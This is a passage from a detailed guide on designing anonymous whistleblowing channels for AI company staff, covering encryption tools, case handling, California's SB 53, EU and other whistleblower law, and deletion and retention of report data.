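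The new protocol has not yet replaced the current one. Berra and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that integration would begin that year. SecureDrop's *Development Roadmap* lists version 2.15.1, from April 2026, as an update to memory management and backups in the existing system. X41 D-Sec's *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application* (2026) found one medium-severity and three low-severity problems in the new application for journalists, but the audit did not cover the protocol.

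Encrypting in the browser is also risky because the browser normally gets the encryption code from the server. An intruder there could send the evaluator altered code that copies the report before encrypting it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) describes WEBCAT, a project that would let browsers verify the code cryptographically. Any company that advertises end-to-end encryption on a web page has the same problem, so reporters should ask who checks the code.

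### Signal and company email

Signal avoids this difficulty because people install it as an app. The two phones agree on a starting key, then replace it and delete old keys as the conversation continues, so someone who steals the current keys can't use them to decrypt messages intercepted earlier. The server only passes on encrypted messages.

For the evaluator, Signal's main weakness is that it keeps the conversation on the phone until someone deletes it. Signal has also long required a phone number to register. A username, like the one Myers gives as his contact address, can hide that number from the other person. But an evaluator who already uses Signal with colleagues would need a separate account, and might forget to switch.

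Signal also works poorly as a company's main channel for reporting concerns. A message goes to one person's phone, so a compliance officer who leaves may take the whole record with them, and copying messages into an investigation file removes the encryption. Signal works better for a first question to a lawyer or an outside adviser.

Ordinary company email protects the evaluator least. Mail servers usually encrypt the connection between them, but the company or its email provider can read the stored messages. Encrypting the text with PGP still leaves the sender, recipient, time and usually the subject line readable.

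| Channel | When the server can read the content | Where the key for reading reports is |
|---|---|---|
| Company email | At any time | With the company or its email provider |
| GlobaLeaks | On arrival, and whenever a participant opens the report | On the server, locked by passwords and the receipt |
| SecureDrop now | On arrival, and for up to a day in memory | On the journalists' separate computer |
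| New SecureDrop protocol | Never, if the browser runs genuine code | With the source and the journalists |
| Signal | Never | On the phones |

### How information leaks around the encryption

When a report arrives, the portal usually emails the recipients. If the email quotes the report or gives its title, the company's mail server has a readable copy of that text. GlobaLeaks can encrypt notifications with PGP, but this is off by default. The connection to the mail server can also be insecure. Ongaro and Fiorillo found that GlobaLeaks accepted any trusted certificate from the mail server, even one issued for a different site, so an attacker on the network could have intercepted notifications. Radically Open Security (2019) had reported a similar problem with unverified certificates seven years earlier. It is safest to tell recipients only that there is a new message and have them log in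 to read it.

Exports create a larger gap, because GlobaLeaks lets recipients download a whole report as a ZIP file that it no longer protects. If an investigator uploads the file to the company's case-management software, that software's administrators control it, and it may be reachable through company-wide search. Ongaro and Fiorillo found that exporting a report left no entry in the audit log. If the evaluator's report later turned up in the launch lead's inbox, investigators could not tell from the log which recipient had exported it. Investigators can reduce the risk by putting only a case number and their own summary in the case-management software.

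Attachments can carry malware in either direction. A malicious file from someone posing as a reporter could take over a recipient's laptop and steal every report open on it. GlobaLeaks advises recipients to open files on a computer that is not connected to any network. It also offers a viewer that opens common formats inside the browser's protective sandbox. The evaluator should be equally careful with files from a recipient, because opening a document can load an image from the internet and reveal the reader's IP address. End-to-end encryption makes these risks harder to manage because the server can't scan files it can't read, so the recipient's device has to scan them.

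The size of an encrypted file can also reveal which document it is. If a stolen database contains an attachment of 3,141,592 bytes and only one company document has that size, the thief can identify the document without decrypting it. According to GlobaLeaks' *Changes in version 5.0.86*, the software began padding messages and files in that release, adding a random amount of about 5% to files. For a 3 MB file this is about 150 KB, which hides the exact size but not the approximate size. The server adds the padding after the upload, so someone watching the evaluator's connection can still measure the file's size accurately.

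Encryption doesn't hide when people write. SecureDrop limits what it stores by keeping only the date and time of each source's newest message. *CoverDrop*, a system developed by the University of Cambridge and The Guardian, goes further by building the channel into a news app. Every copy of the app sends cover traffic, so a real message to a journalist looks like the traffic from any other copy. A company could in principle do the same with an app that all its staff use, but the app would have to run on devices the company doesn't control.

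### Key control at hotline vendors

A company that buys a hotline has to find out who can decrypt reports, and the vendor's features can help show this. Any feature that processes a report's content, such as EQS Group's transcription or EthicsPortal's metadata removal, can run only where that content is unencrypted. On a phone hotline, the operator hears the report before any software can encrypt it.

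Another test is whether a reporter can reset a forgotten password and still read the old conversation. If so, something other than the password can unlock it. The vendor may hold the key, or an administrator may have an escrow copy. If the vendor tells reporters who lose their password to start again, it may have encrypted the data with the password, or it may have no way to check who is asking for a reset.

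A company should get written answers to these questions before signing a contract, and publish them for staff:

- Where does the service generate the keys, and where does it decrypt reports?
- Can the vendor's employees read a report, for instance during a support call?
- Which of the customer's administrators can reset a recipient's account or add a recipient?
- Does the vendor use other companies for hosting, translation or transcription, and do they receive plaintext?
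- If a court orders the vendor to hand over a report, can it produce a readable copy, and will it tell the customer first?

A vendor that can read reports may still be a reasonable choice if the accused manager would find it harder to influence the vendor's staff than the company's IT department. But the evaluator would then rely on the vendor's contract and conduct rather than on encryption, and the company should state this in its policy.

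## Who handles a report and what the law requires

However well the channel encrypts the evaluator's report, someone at the company has to read it and act on it. From then on, the evaluator depends on the company's procedures for who opens the report, whom they tell and what they write down.

### From receipt to closure

Suppose the channel sends each report to a compliance officer, the officer's deputy and an outside director. The compliance officer opens a report and reads all of it, but does not learn who wrote it. The first reply should confirm that the report has arrived and give the date of the next message.

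The officer then triages the report by deciding how urgent it is and what kind of investigation it needs. The model is already on sale and the missing test concerned cyberattacks, so this report takes priority over a complaint about expenses. The officer can decide that without consulting anyone on the launch team. The protection at this step is need-to-know access, which means people see only the parts of a report they need in order to act on it.

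The compliance officer has to check for conflicts of interest before anyone else sees the report. The reporting form can help by listing the recipients and letting the evaluator mark anyone the report concerns, so that the server never gives that person a key or sends them a notification. Removing an accused recipient afterwards is too late. But the evaluator may not know that the chief technology officer approved the launch, so the compliance officer should also check the launch approvals and the organisation chart. These records are safer than asking possible investigators whether they worked on the launch, because the question would reveal that someone had complained about it.

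The officer assigns the case to an investigator outside the chief technology officer's department. The investigator receives a case number, a summary in the officer's words and the locations of the checklist and the two folders. The investigator finds files in the second folder but can't tell whether they are the results of the required test.

Perhaps ten people at the company could assess the report, and the evaluator who filed it is one of them. If the investigator picks one at random, there is a one-in-ten chance of asking the evaluator to review their own report. The evaluator would have to pretend it was someone else's, or decline and attract attention. The other nine may be close colleagues who would guess what the question was about. An expert from another team or an outside firm is a safer choice. The investigator can also ask only whether certain files cover a given test on a given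 model version, and include files from launches that nobody has complained about.

Nobody needs the evaluator's name until the evaluator agrees to an interview, though some reporters give their name from the start. Once the name is known, a custodian who takes no part in the investigation can hold it apart from the case file. GlobaLeaks offers such a role, and a recipient who wants the name has to ask the custodian for it. Before agreeing, the custodian should ask the evaluator for consent through the channel, explaining who would receive the name and why. Consent covers only that recipient, so if the evaluator has agreed to tell the investigator, the custodian must ask again before telling the chief technology officer.

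An access log of which recipients opened or exported the report can help trace a leak, but it won't show whether a recipient photographed the screen or talked about the report. Someone other than the recipients has to review the log, and it should leave out the evaluator's visits.

Suppose the expert finds that the files belong to an older version of the model, and that nobody tested the new one. The investigator needs someone with the power to order the test or withdraw the model. That person needs the finding and its supporting documents, but not the report. The chief technology officer would normally decide but approved the launch, so the case should go to the chief executive, or to the outside director if the chief executive was involved too. The company should write this route down in advance. Otherwise a compliance officer has to decide, under pressure, to bypass an executive who may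 influence their pay.

Before closing the case, the officer tells the evaluator what the investigation found and what the company did, then allows a few weeks for a reply, because the evaluator may notice, for example, that the investigator looked at the wrong test. A company would normally watch for retaliation after closure, which is difficult when it doesn't know who made the report. It can instead review every dismissal, demotion and poor appraisal in the department over the following year. This also protects colleagues whom a manager wrongly suspects of reporting.

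### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a few of these steps. It applies to frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must offer an anonymous process, according to the statute's text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

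According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026. That count relied on public information about training runs, and more companies probably meet both conditions now because of their newer models.

The process must accept two kinds of concern. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

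- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The other kind of concern is a breach of SB 53's own transparency rules.

The evaluator's concern may not qualify as a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI reads the definition as excluding attacks that a person directs, however large. On that reading, the definition doesn't cover the danger if the missing test measures how well the model helps human attackers. The transparency rules fit better because a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer promised the test in its framework, skipping it breaks the law, and the evaluator doesn't need to estimate how many people might die. If the developer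 promised it only in an internal policy, SB 53 may not cover the concern at all.

SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process without defining the term, and it does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify a report's author. A web form that requires no login and provides a receipt would clearly satisfy the requirement to accept anonymous disclosures. An ordinary email address that accepts messages from throwaway accounts might also satisfy it, but the evaluator would be mostly responsible for staying anonymous.

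The company must also give the reporter a monthly update on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. The software therefore needs a place to post updates where the reporter can read them without giving a name, and it needs to remind the officer when an update is due. Any inactivity timer has to leave the reporter enough time to read the update. Posting the updates for all open cases on the same day each month would make it harder to link a visit to a particular report. SB 53 does not expressly require a way for the reporter to reply, so a page listing the status of each case by number might comply. The law also does not specify when the updates end. A company could stop them by closing the case early, which is a good reason to require a second person to approve closure.

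At least once a quarter, the company must share the "disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. This makes it harder for a compliance department to bury a report, but it also means many more people read it. Suppose the company has 12 officers and 9 directors, and each reader has a 1% chance of letting something slip. With three recipients, the chance of a leak is about 3%. Adding the 21 officers and directors raises it to about 21%.

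A careful company would remove identifying details from a report before sending it to the directors. It is unclear whether this would comply, since the statute refers to the disclosures themselves, not summaries. The safest approach may be to keep the substance of the allegation, redact only what could identify the reporter, and let the outside director compare the redacted version with the original.

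The quarterly duty to share reports with officers and directors does not apply to any officer or director whom a covered employee has accused of wrongdoing. The software must therefore let the compliance officer mark who is accused and produce a different packet for each reader. Case numbers should not run in sequence, because a director who receives cases 1, 2 and 4 will notice that case 3 is missing.

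The exception removes the duty to show the report to an accused officer, but it doesn't forbid the company to do so. It also depends on what the employee alleges. If the evaluator accuses only the launch lead, and the investigator later discovers the chief technology officer's role, the exception doesn't clearly apply. The evaluator could fix this by accusing the officer in a later message, but would first have to hear about the discovery.

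### Gaps in SB 53's protection

Under SB 53, an employee can use the anonymous process with a good-faith belief, but is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe". The Institute for Law & AI warns that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the law. The evaluator is probably protected, because a completed checklist beside an empty folder is reasonable cause, but a colleague who passed on a rumour might not be.

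The ban also lists who may receive a protected disclosure. Inside the company, the recipient must be either someone with authority over the reporter or another *covered* employee with authority to investigate. A compliance officer with no safety duties may not fit either category. California's general whistleblower statute has a wider list, but it protects only reports of legal violations. Adding a senior member of the safety staff as a recipient would reduce the uncertainty, provided that person had no part in the launch.

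Enforcement is weak. SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million for failures such as not publishing documents, making false statements and breaching the framework, but not for a missing or badly run channel. The Institute puts the state's fine for violating whistleblower protections at up to $10,000. An employee who suffers retaliation can also sue, and a court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins.

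### Checking "covered" status without a name

SB 53 gives covered employees the right to use the anonymous process. These are staff whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes harm. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could therefore include everyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only part of the safety team. An evaluator who tests for dangerous abilities qualifies on almost any reading. Contractors generally don't qualify, even though frontier developers often hire them to test models.

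A company that wanted to limit the process to covered employees could put it behind a staff login, but this would end anonymity. It could instead issue blind-signature tokens only to covered employees, but this would narrow the possible authors to that group. If 100 of a company's 3,000 employees are covered, this reveals log<sub>2</sub>(3,000/100) ≈ 4.9 of the 11.6 bits needed to identify one employee, before the evaluator writes anything.

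The extra loss of anonymity is smaller if the report's content already suggests that its author is on the safety team. If 60 people could have written the report and 40 of them are covered, the token reveals about 0.6 bits. The company may also find it hard to decide who gets a token, because it may not have a list of covered employees. It can meet SB 53's duty to tell them about their rights by posting a notice in the workplace, which doesn't require such a list.

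A company has little reason to check whether an anonymous reporter is a covered employee. Covered status matters mainly if the reporter later sues over retaliation, and by then they have given their name. A missing test is equally dangerous whether an evaluator or a designer reports it. Opening the channel to all staff and contractors removes the need to check and increases the number of people who could have sent any given report. The Institute considers reporters easier to identify if a company excludes non-covered employees.

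### The European Union's rules

European law concentrates on confidentiality. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires member states to make private employers with 50 or more workers set up an internal reporting channel. The employer can run the channel or hire an outside operator, who must meet the same requirements. An impartial person or department must follow up on reports and stay in touch with the person who made the report.

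In the EU, the employer must acknowledge a report within seven days. It then has up to three months to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. An evaluator in Dublin might therefore hear nothing of substance for about 14 weeks. One in California should have had three updates by then, although SB 53 does not require the employer to confirm that the report arrived.

Only authorised staff who receive or follow up on reports may learn the reporter's identity, unless the reporter explicitly consents. The same rule covers any other information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce who the reporter is. For example, if only three people objected at a product launch meeting, the investigator should not mention the objection to the launch lead without the reporter's consent, even if the report contains no name.

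An employer may disclose the reporter's identity without consent only where national or EU law imposes a necessary and proportionate obligation to do so in an official investigation or court proceedings. The employer must normally tell the reporter first. One purpose of this exception is to protect the accused person's right to a defence. The launch lead, as the accused, is entitled to a hearing and to see their file, so investigators should build that file from the checklist and the test records and keep the evaluator's messages out of it as far as the law allows.

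The Directive lets each member state decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports. Evaluators in different member states who send the same anonymous report may therefore have different rights to a follow-up. An anonymous reporter who is later identified is still protected from retaliation if the report otherwise qualified.

European rules on proof also favour the reporter more than California's. Once the evaluator shows that they made a report and suffered harm, a European court must presume retaliation, and the employer has to justify its decision. In California, the evaluator must first show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. This is harder if the report was anonymous, because the company can say it didn't know who wrote it.

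The European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) extends the Directive to breaches of the AI Act. This protection applies from August 2026, according to the information site artificialintelligenceact.eu, which warns that some member states may implement it late. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the general start date of 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). An evaluator in the EU therefore needs to know whether the AI Act requires the missing test and whether that requirement already applies. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without strictly breaking it, but not dangers that no EU rule addresses.

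### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, does not require an internal channel. Its original version had a section protecting employees, contractors and others, but the legislature removed it by amendment, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report serious dangers, even if no law has been broken.

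Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also bars retaliation against covered employees and requires developers to tell them their rights, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous process as an advance on California law, although California's SB 53 already requires one.

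Illinois's annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, may be the more important difference. If auditors examine the reporting channel as well as the safety framework, staff will have some outside evidence of how the channel works.

| Law | Who must run a channel | Anonymous reports | Replies to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Required | Monthly |
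| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Required | Monthly |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Private employers with 50 or more workers | Each member state decides | Acknowledgement within 7 days, then feedback within three months |

No federal law fills the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill would ban retaliation but would not require companies to run a reporting channel. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence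 bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the bill much broader than SB 53 because it has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The evaluator could report a dangerous launch without finding that the company broke a promise in its framework.

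Another proposal, a House package, would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of one of its sponsors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of its bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. If Congress replaced SB 53 without copying its internal process, the duty to offer an anonymous channel could disappear even as protection from retaliation improved.

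### Voluntary standards

Two voluntary standards cover some of what the laws leave out. ISO 37002, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2021, divides the work into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding reports. Its principles are trust, impartiality and protection. It defines wrongdoing as conduct that can cause harm, so the evaluator's concern would qualify whether or not anyone had broken a law. It is a guideline, and a company can claim to follow it without having passed any outside test.

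The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International wrote its 2013 principles for legislators, and they focus on the reporter's rights. The principles count specific dangers to public health and safety as wrongdoing and call for full protection of anonymous reporters who are later identified without their consent. A company could use ISO 37002 to organise its caseload and Transparency International's principles to check what it promises staff. Both suit an AI company better than SB 53 does in the scope of concerns they cover, because neither sets a casualty threshold.

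### Whether the legal department should run the channel

The Institute for Law & AI argues that employees may not come forward if the channel is run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. The National Whistleblower Center gives a similar warning about company lawyers. When a company lawyer interviews an employee, attorney–client privilege normally belongs to the company. The company can keep the conversation secret from a regulator or reveal it, and the employee can't veto either decision.

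Companies still have good reasons to involve lawyers. A report may start a legal deadline that a safety researcher would miss. SB 53, for example, gives a developer 15 days from discovery to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lawyers also know when the company must preserve evidence. Sending every report to one office also helps, because its staff can notice when three teams have complained about the same checklist and are more likely to treat similar cases alike.

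The lawyers' loyalty to the company matters more for some allegations than for others. If the launch lead deceived the company, the company and the evaluator both want the truth. If the company has told the public that it ran the test, an honest investigation could produce evidence for penalizing the company, and the lawyers have to think about limiting the damage. The evaluator can't know in advance which case it will be, since that may depend on who knew about the missing test.

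Anonymity removes part of the danger, because lawyers can't disclose a name they don't have, but they could still narrow the investigation or close it early. A company can handle reports centrally without putting its lawyers in charge. An ethics office that reports to an outside director could receive the reports, hold any names and decide when to close a case. When it needs advice on deadlines or evidence, it could give the lawyers a summary. That office should also send the quarterly packet straight to the directors, because if the legal department edits it first, the directors can't tell what the lawyers left out.

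## Deleting conversation data and keeping necessary records

When the compliance officer closes the evaluator's case, the server still holds the report, about a dozen messages, the dates of the evaluator's visits and the keys to all of it. The company has to decide what to delete and how long to keep the rest.

### What deletion prevents and what it costs

Deleting old reports limits what an intruder can steal. If staff file 40 reports a year, a breach exposes about seven when the channel deletes each report after 60 days, and 280 when it keeps them for seven years. GlobaLeaks deletes reports after 90 days by default and warns that an archive becomes more valuable, and riskier to hold, when recipients leave old reports in it.

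Deletion also limits what people with lawful access can do later. If a routine timer erased a conversation before anyone expected a lawsuit, the company cannot hand it over in response to a subpoena. After a takeover or a change of management, new executives inherit whatever remains in the archive, and they may care less about their predecessors' promises to whistleblowers.

Old text may also become easier to trace to its author as models improve, and an evaluator writing in 2026 can't test a report against the models of 2033. Deleting the text removes that risk, unless someone has already copied it.

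Deletion most immediately hampers the investigation, because a recipient who reopens the case after three months can't check exactly which folder the evaluator described. It also destroys proof that the company was warned. If the untested model later helps someone carry out a cyberattack and executives say that nobody had raised the missing test, the report that would contradict their claim will be gone.

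The evaluator may need the same report in a retaliation case, to prove that it existed, that they wrote it and when the company received it. After deletion, the company's account may be the only one left. Leaving a copy with the evaluator's own lawyer is safer than keeping one at home, where anyone who found it would know who had written the report.

Deletion also benefits a company that has something to hide, so the rules should give recipients as little discretion as possible over what to delete and when.

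### What an inactivity timer has to define

An inactivity timer deletes a conversation after a set number of days without activity. AIWI's *Third Opinion*, an advice service for AI staff, deletes all data about a question at the user's request or after 21 days of inactivity. AIWI does not define "activity", so a company that adopted the rule would have to define it.

The narrowest definition of activity counts only new messages. A broader one also counts logins, so the evaluator can prevent a conversation from being deleted by checking it. The server then has to store the date of the last visit, and a series of visit times can narrow down the suspects. The server can reduce that risk by storing only the latest date, without the time, and overwriting it at each visit. Automatic events such as reminders should not count, because they would prevent abandoned conversations from ever being deleted.

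The company also has to decide whose activity resets the timer. If only the evaluator's activity counts, a recipient who wants the report deleted can stay silent and hope the evaluator stops checking. If the recipient's activity also counts, the recipient can keep the conversation indefinitely by commenting every 20 days. The company could address both problems by pausing the timer whenever it owes the evaluator an answer or an update, and by setting a maximum period after closure that no comment can extend.

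SecureDrop's *Working with Documents* describes two levels of deletion. A journalist can delete a source's messages and files, which leaves the codename working, or delete the whole account, which destroys all information about the source and disables the codename. SecureDrop suggests deleting only messages and files for routine clearing when the conversation may not be over. But deleting all messages also deletes replies that the source has not yet read. A recipient at the evaluator's company who cleared the conversation on day 31 could erase an update posted on day 30 before the source read it. The software should block routine deletion of unread replies for a fixed period after the recipient posts them.

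A warning before deletion can easily reach the recipients of a report but not the reporter. AIWI stores no email addresses, so it can't notify users. It tells them to log in every one or two days after submitting a question, and every three to five days while they wait for answers. *How expiration dates work*, a help page for a reporting product subject to Swedish law, describes emails sent a week before the system deletes a case. If only recipients get this warning, they can save a copy while the reporter loses access without notice. The portal can partly correct this by showing the reporter the deletion date at every visit.

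If a company deletes data on request, a manager who finds the evaluator's receipt could read the report and then ask the company to delete it. A seven-day delay would give the evaluator a chance to cancel, but it would also keep the data for a week even if the evaluator urgently needed it removed. Immediate deletion suits Third Opinion because it has no duty to investigate, but a company may have to refuse a deletion request while it investigates.

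### Why a 21-day timer conflicts with monthly updates

Suppose the evaluator's company uses a 21-day timer that only messages can reset.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator submits the report |
| 2 | The evaluator answers the recipient's question, and the timer restarts |
| 23 | The timer deletes the conversation and the receipt |
| 30 | The monthly update that SB 53 requires is due, but the evaluator has no way to read it |

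When the evaluator logs in on day 30, the portal rejects the receipt. The evaluator can't tell whether the company closed the case, the timer ran out, or they miscopied a digit. A short message from the recipient on day 9 would only postpone the deletion to day 30, when the update is due.

In AIWI's worked example of the Third Opinion process, the experts' answers arrive over three weeks, exactly as long as the timer. AIWI's staff can presumably avoid the problem by sending a message before it runs out.

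The timer therefore has to be longer than the longest gap between updates that the rules allow. With monthly updates, that gap is 31 days. If an update might be a week late, the timer has to be longer than 38 days, assuming each update restarts it. If only the evaluator's visits restart the timer, it also has to cover the time the evaluator takes to return. Allowing 14 days for that gives 31 + 7 + 14 = 52 days, so a 60-day timer would work in either case.

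European employers need to keep reports for longer than GlobaLeaks' default of 90 days, because the EU allows them three months, or up to 92 days, to give feedback after acknowledging a report. GlobaLeaks describes an expiry date set from the channel's retention period and does not mention activity resetting it. If the default 90 days run from submission, the software would delete the report about a week before the last lawful day for feedback.

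Recipients can postpone the deletion date, but the new date must be at least 90 days away, and the extension can't exceed twice the channel's normal period. A channel with a 90-day period therefore allows up to 180 days. With a 21-day period the limit is 42 days, which is below the 90-day minimum, so recipients might not be able to postpone deletion at all. A company that wants a short period should test whether postponement works before relying on it, and check whether a new period applies to reports already on the server.

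### Starting the timer at closure

A company can avoid the conflict by starting the deletion timer only when it closes the case, so that a period without messages during the investigation doesn't trigger deletion. Several commercial products work this way. SpeakUp's *How does the data retention work?* explains that the recipient of a report in its reporting tool chooses a retention period when closing the case. Factorial, a personnel software company, starts counting when a complaint is completed, discarded or archived. Whispli, another reporting tool, locks an archived report and schedules its deletion.

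| Service | When the period starts | Length | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Opinion | Last activity | 21 days | AIWI deletes all conversation data |
| SpeakUp | When a recipient sets a period, at or after closure | 1 month to 10 years by default | The software clears the fields that the company selected |
| Factorial | Final status | 3 months by default, up to 120 | A manager has to delete the complaint by hand |
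| Whispli | Archiving | The policy the recipient selects | The software deletes the report |

These products differ in how much of the deletion process they leave to the recipient. In SpeakUp, choosing a retention period is optional unless an administrator makes it compulsory, so a closed case may have no deletion date. In Factorial, a complaint is only marked as ready for deletion when its retention period expires, and a busy manager could leave it undeleted for years.

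A closure timer also lets whoever closes cases control when conversations are deleted. A compliance officer could close the evaluator's case early to start the countdown, or never close it and keep the conversation forever. The company can prevent early closure by requiring a second person to approve it, and the outside director could review every case still open after a year. Waiting sixty days after closure to delete the conversation would give the evaluator time to read the outcome, object to it and save anything a lawyer might need.

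### Erasing the data on the server

Deleting a database record doesn't normally erase its contents. SQLite, the database that GlobaLeaks uses, marks the space as free and leaves the old text in the file until new data replaces it. GlobaLeaks turns on a setting called secure_delete, which makes SQLite overwrite deleted content with zeros. SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* notes that this setting is normally off because overwriting takes extra disk activity.

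GlobaLeaks also turns on auto_vacuum, which moves empty pages to the end of the database file and cuts them off. This shrinks the file but doesn't wipe anything. *Why SQLite Forensics?*, by the data recovery toolmaker Belkasoft, notes that an investigator may be able to recover the removed pages from an unencrypted disk. Both settings therefore need to be on, so that the pages already contain zeros when SQLite cuts them off.

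GlobaLeaks stores attachments as separate files and overwrites each deleted file three times, with zeros, then ones, then random bits. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft for the American standards agency NIST, advises against multiple passes because they add very little protection. One pass is nearly as effective as three on a magnetic disk, but even three may not fully erase a file on a solid-state drive.

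Solid-state drives spread writes across their memory cells so that no cell wears out early. When software overwrites a file with zeros, the drive may put the zeros in different cells and leave the old data in place. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that users can't reach all of these cells through normal commands. File systems can cause a similar problem. O'Reilly's *SQLITE_SECURE_DELETE* explains that if the file system writes a change to a new block, the old data may survive on the device. According to Android's *enable secure_delete by default*, a note on a change to the phone software, only a process with direct access to the storage device could read what remains. Someone who has taken the drive might therefore recover the data, but someone who has only copied the database could not.

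Many drives have a built-in command that erases everything, including the hidden cells. It usually works on the whole drive, so the company can't use it to delete only the evaluator's report.

### Destroying the key instead

If the server holds a report only in encrypted form, destroying every copy of the key makes all remaining copies of the report unreadable. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that this takes a fraction of a second and may be the only option in cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical drive. They advise against relying on it if the drive held unencrypted data before encryption began, or if someone may have a backup of the key.

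Each report in GlobaLeaks has its own key, so the software can in principle destroy one report without affecting the rest. To do so, it has to erase every participant's encrypted copy of that key, along with any copy that key escrow created.

The encrypted copies of a report's key can also survive in a drive's hidden cells. A recipient's copy is the most dangerous, because the private key that unlocks it stays in use for other reports. Someone who recovered the old report and that copy could open the report with the recipient's current private key. Erasing the private key would prevent this, but the recipient would lose access to every other case.

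The company could solve the problem by storing an extra key for each report on a separate device. The server would need both this key and the recipient's key to open a report, and the company would destroy the extra key when the timer ran out. A 256-bit key takes 32 bytes, so the keys for 280 reports would fit in about 9 kilobytes, and the company could erase the whole device and rewrite the keys it still needed. A second device holding the same keys would protect against the first one failing, but the company would have to delete each key from both.

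NIST (2025) released the final guidelines on 26 September 2025, which give more detail on erasing keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the storage device. A company should ask its vendor which deletion method it uses and where every copy of the key is, because "we delete your data" could refer to any of the methods.

### Backups, exports and logs

A backup made the night before deletion still contains the whole conversation. GlobaLeaks' *Backup and restore* warns that an archive includes reports, attachments and encryption material, and tells operators to delete copies they no longer need. If the company keeps nightly backups for 30 days, a conversation that the timer deletes on day 23 remains in the backups until about day 53. The portal should show the evaluator the later deletion date, or both dates.

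In the guide for its development version, GlobaLeaks describes automatic backups that administrators limit by number, not age. Keeping fourteen backups preserves two weeks of data if they run daily, but more than three months if they run weekly. If backups stop running, the old ones may remain indefinitely because no new ones replace them. GlobaLeaks previously made a backup at each software update and deleted it after 15 days, which set a clearer limit on how long backups were kept.

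Changing a recipient's password doesn't protect old backups because, as GlobaLeaks explains, each backup opens with the passwords in use when the server made it. GlobaLeaks suggests keeping a secure record of old passwords if anyone may need the data, but a company that wants deletion to work should destroy those records. If key escrow is on, an administrator who has kept the escrow key can open any backup without the passwords.

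Restoring a backup can also bring back a deleted report. The expiry timer would presumably delete it again if the report's expiry date had passed, but not if the evaluator had asked for it to be deleted before that date. The company therefore needs to keep a list of deleted case numbers outside the backup and check it after every restore.

The portal cannot delete copies stored elsewhere. A recipient may have exported the report, printed it or pasted a paragraph into an email that the company's mail system may keep for years. The vendor's web server may also hold connection logs that expire on a separate date. Each recipient should confirm that they have destroyed their copies before the compliance officer marks the conversation as deleted. Recipients who worked only inside the portal would have none to destroy. The vendor's contract should limit how long it keeps logs and backups.

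### Expired receipts are harder to guess

Deleting reports sooner also leaves fewer active receipts for an attacker to guess. At 40 reports a year, a channel that deletes reports after 60 days has about 7 active receipts, while one that keeps them for seven years has 280. A guess is about 43 times as likely to open a report in the second channel, which is equivalent to shortening every receipt by 5.4 bits.

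Expiring receipts protects against attackers who try to guess them on the login page. It doesn't help if an attacker copied the database earlier, because the expired receipts still open the reports in that copy. The company can let a receipt expire long before it deletes the case record, because the evaluator needs the receipt only while there is a conversation to read.

### What European law requires

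The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires employers to keep a record of every report they receive, but only for as long as is necessary and proportionate to comply with the Directive or other EU or national law. They must also delete, without undue delay, any personal data that is clearly irrelevant to a report. An employer would therefore break these rules if it used a 21-day timer that erased all trace of the evaluator's report during the investigation, or if it kept every message forever in case it proved useful.

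National law can be more specific. According to *How expiration dates work*, a Swedish employer may not keep a case for more than two years after closing it. The reporting product described on that help page automatically sets a case to expire two years after the report arrives, which could be during a long investigation. Recipients can postpone the date while they are still investigating, according to *Change expiration date* on the same help site.

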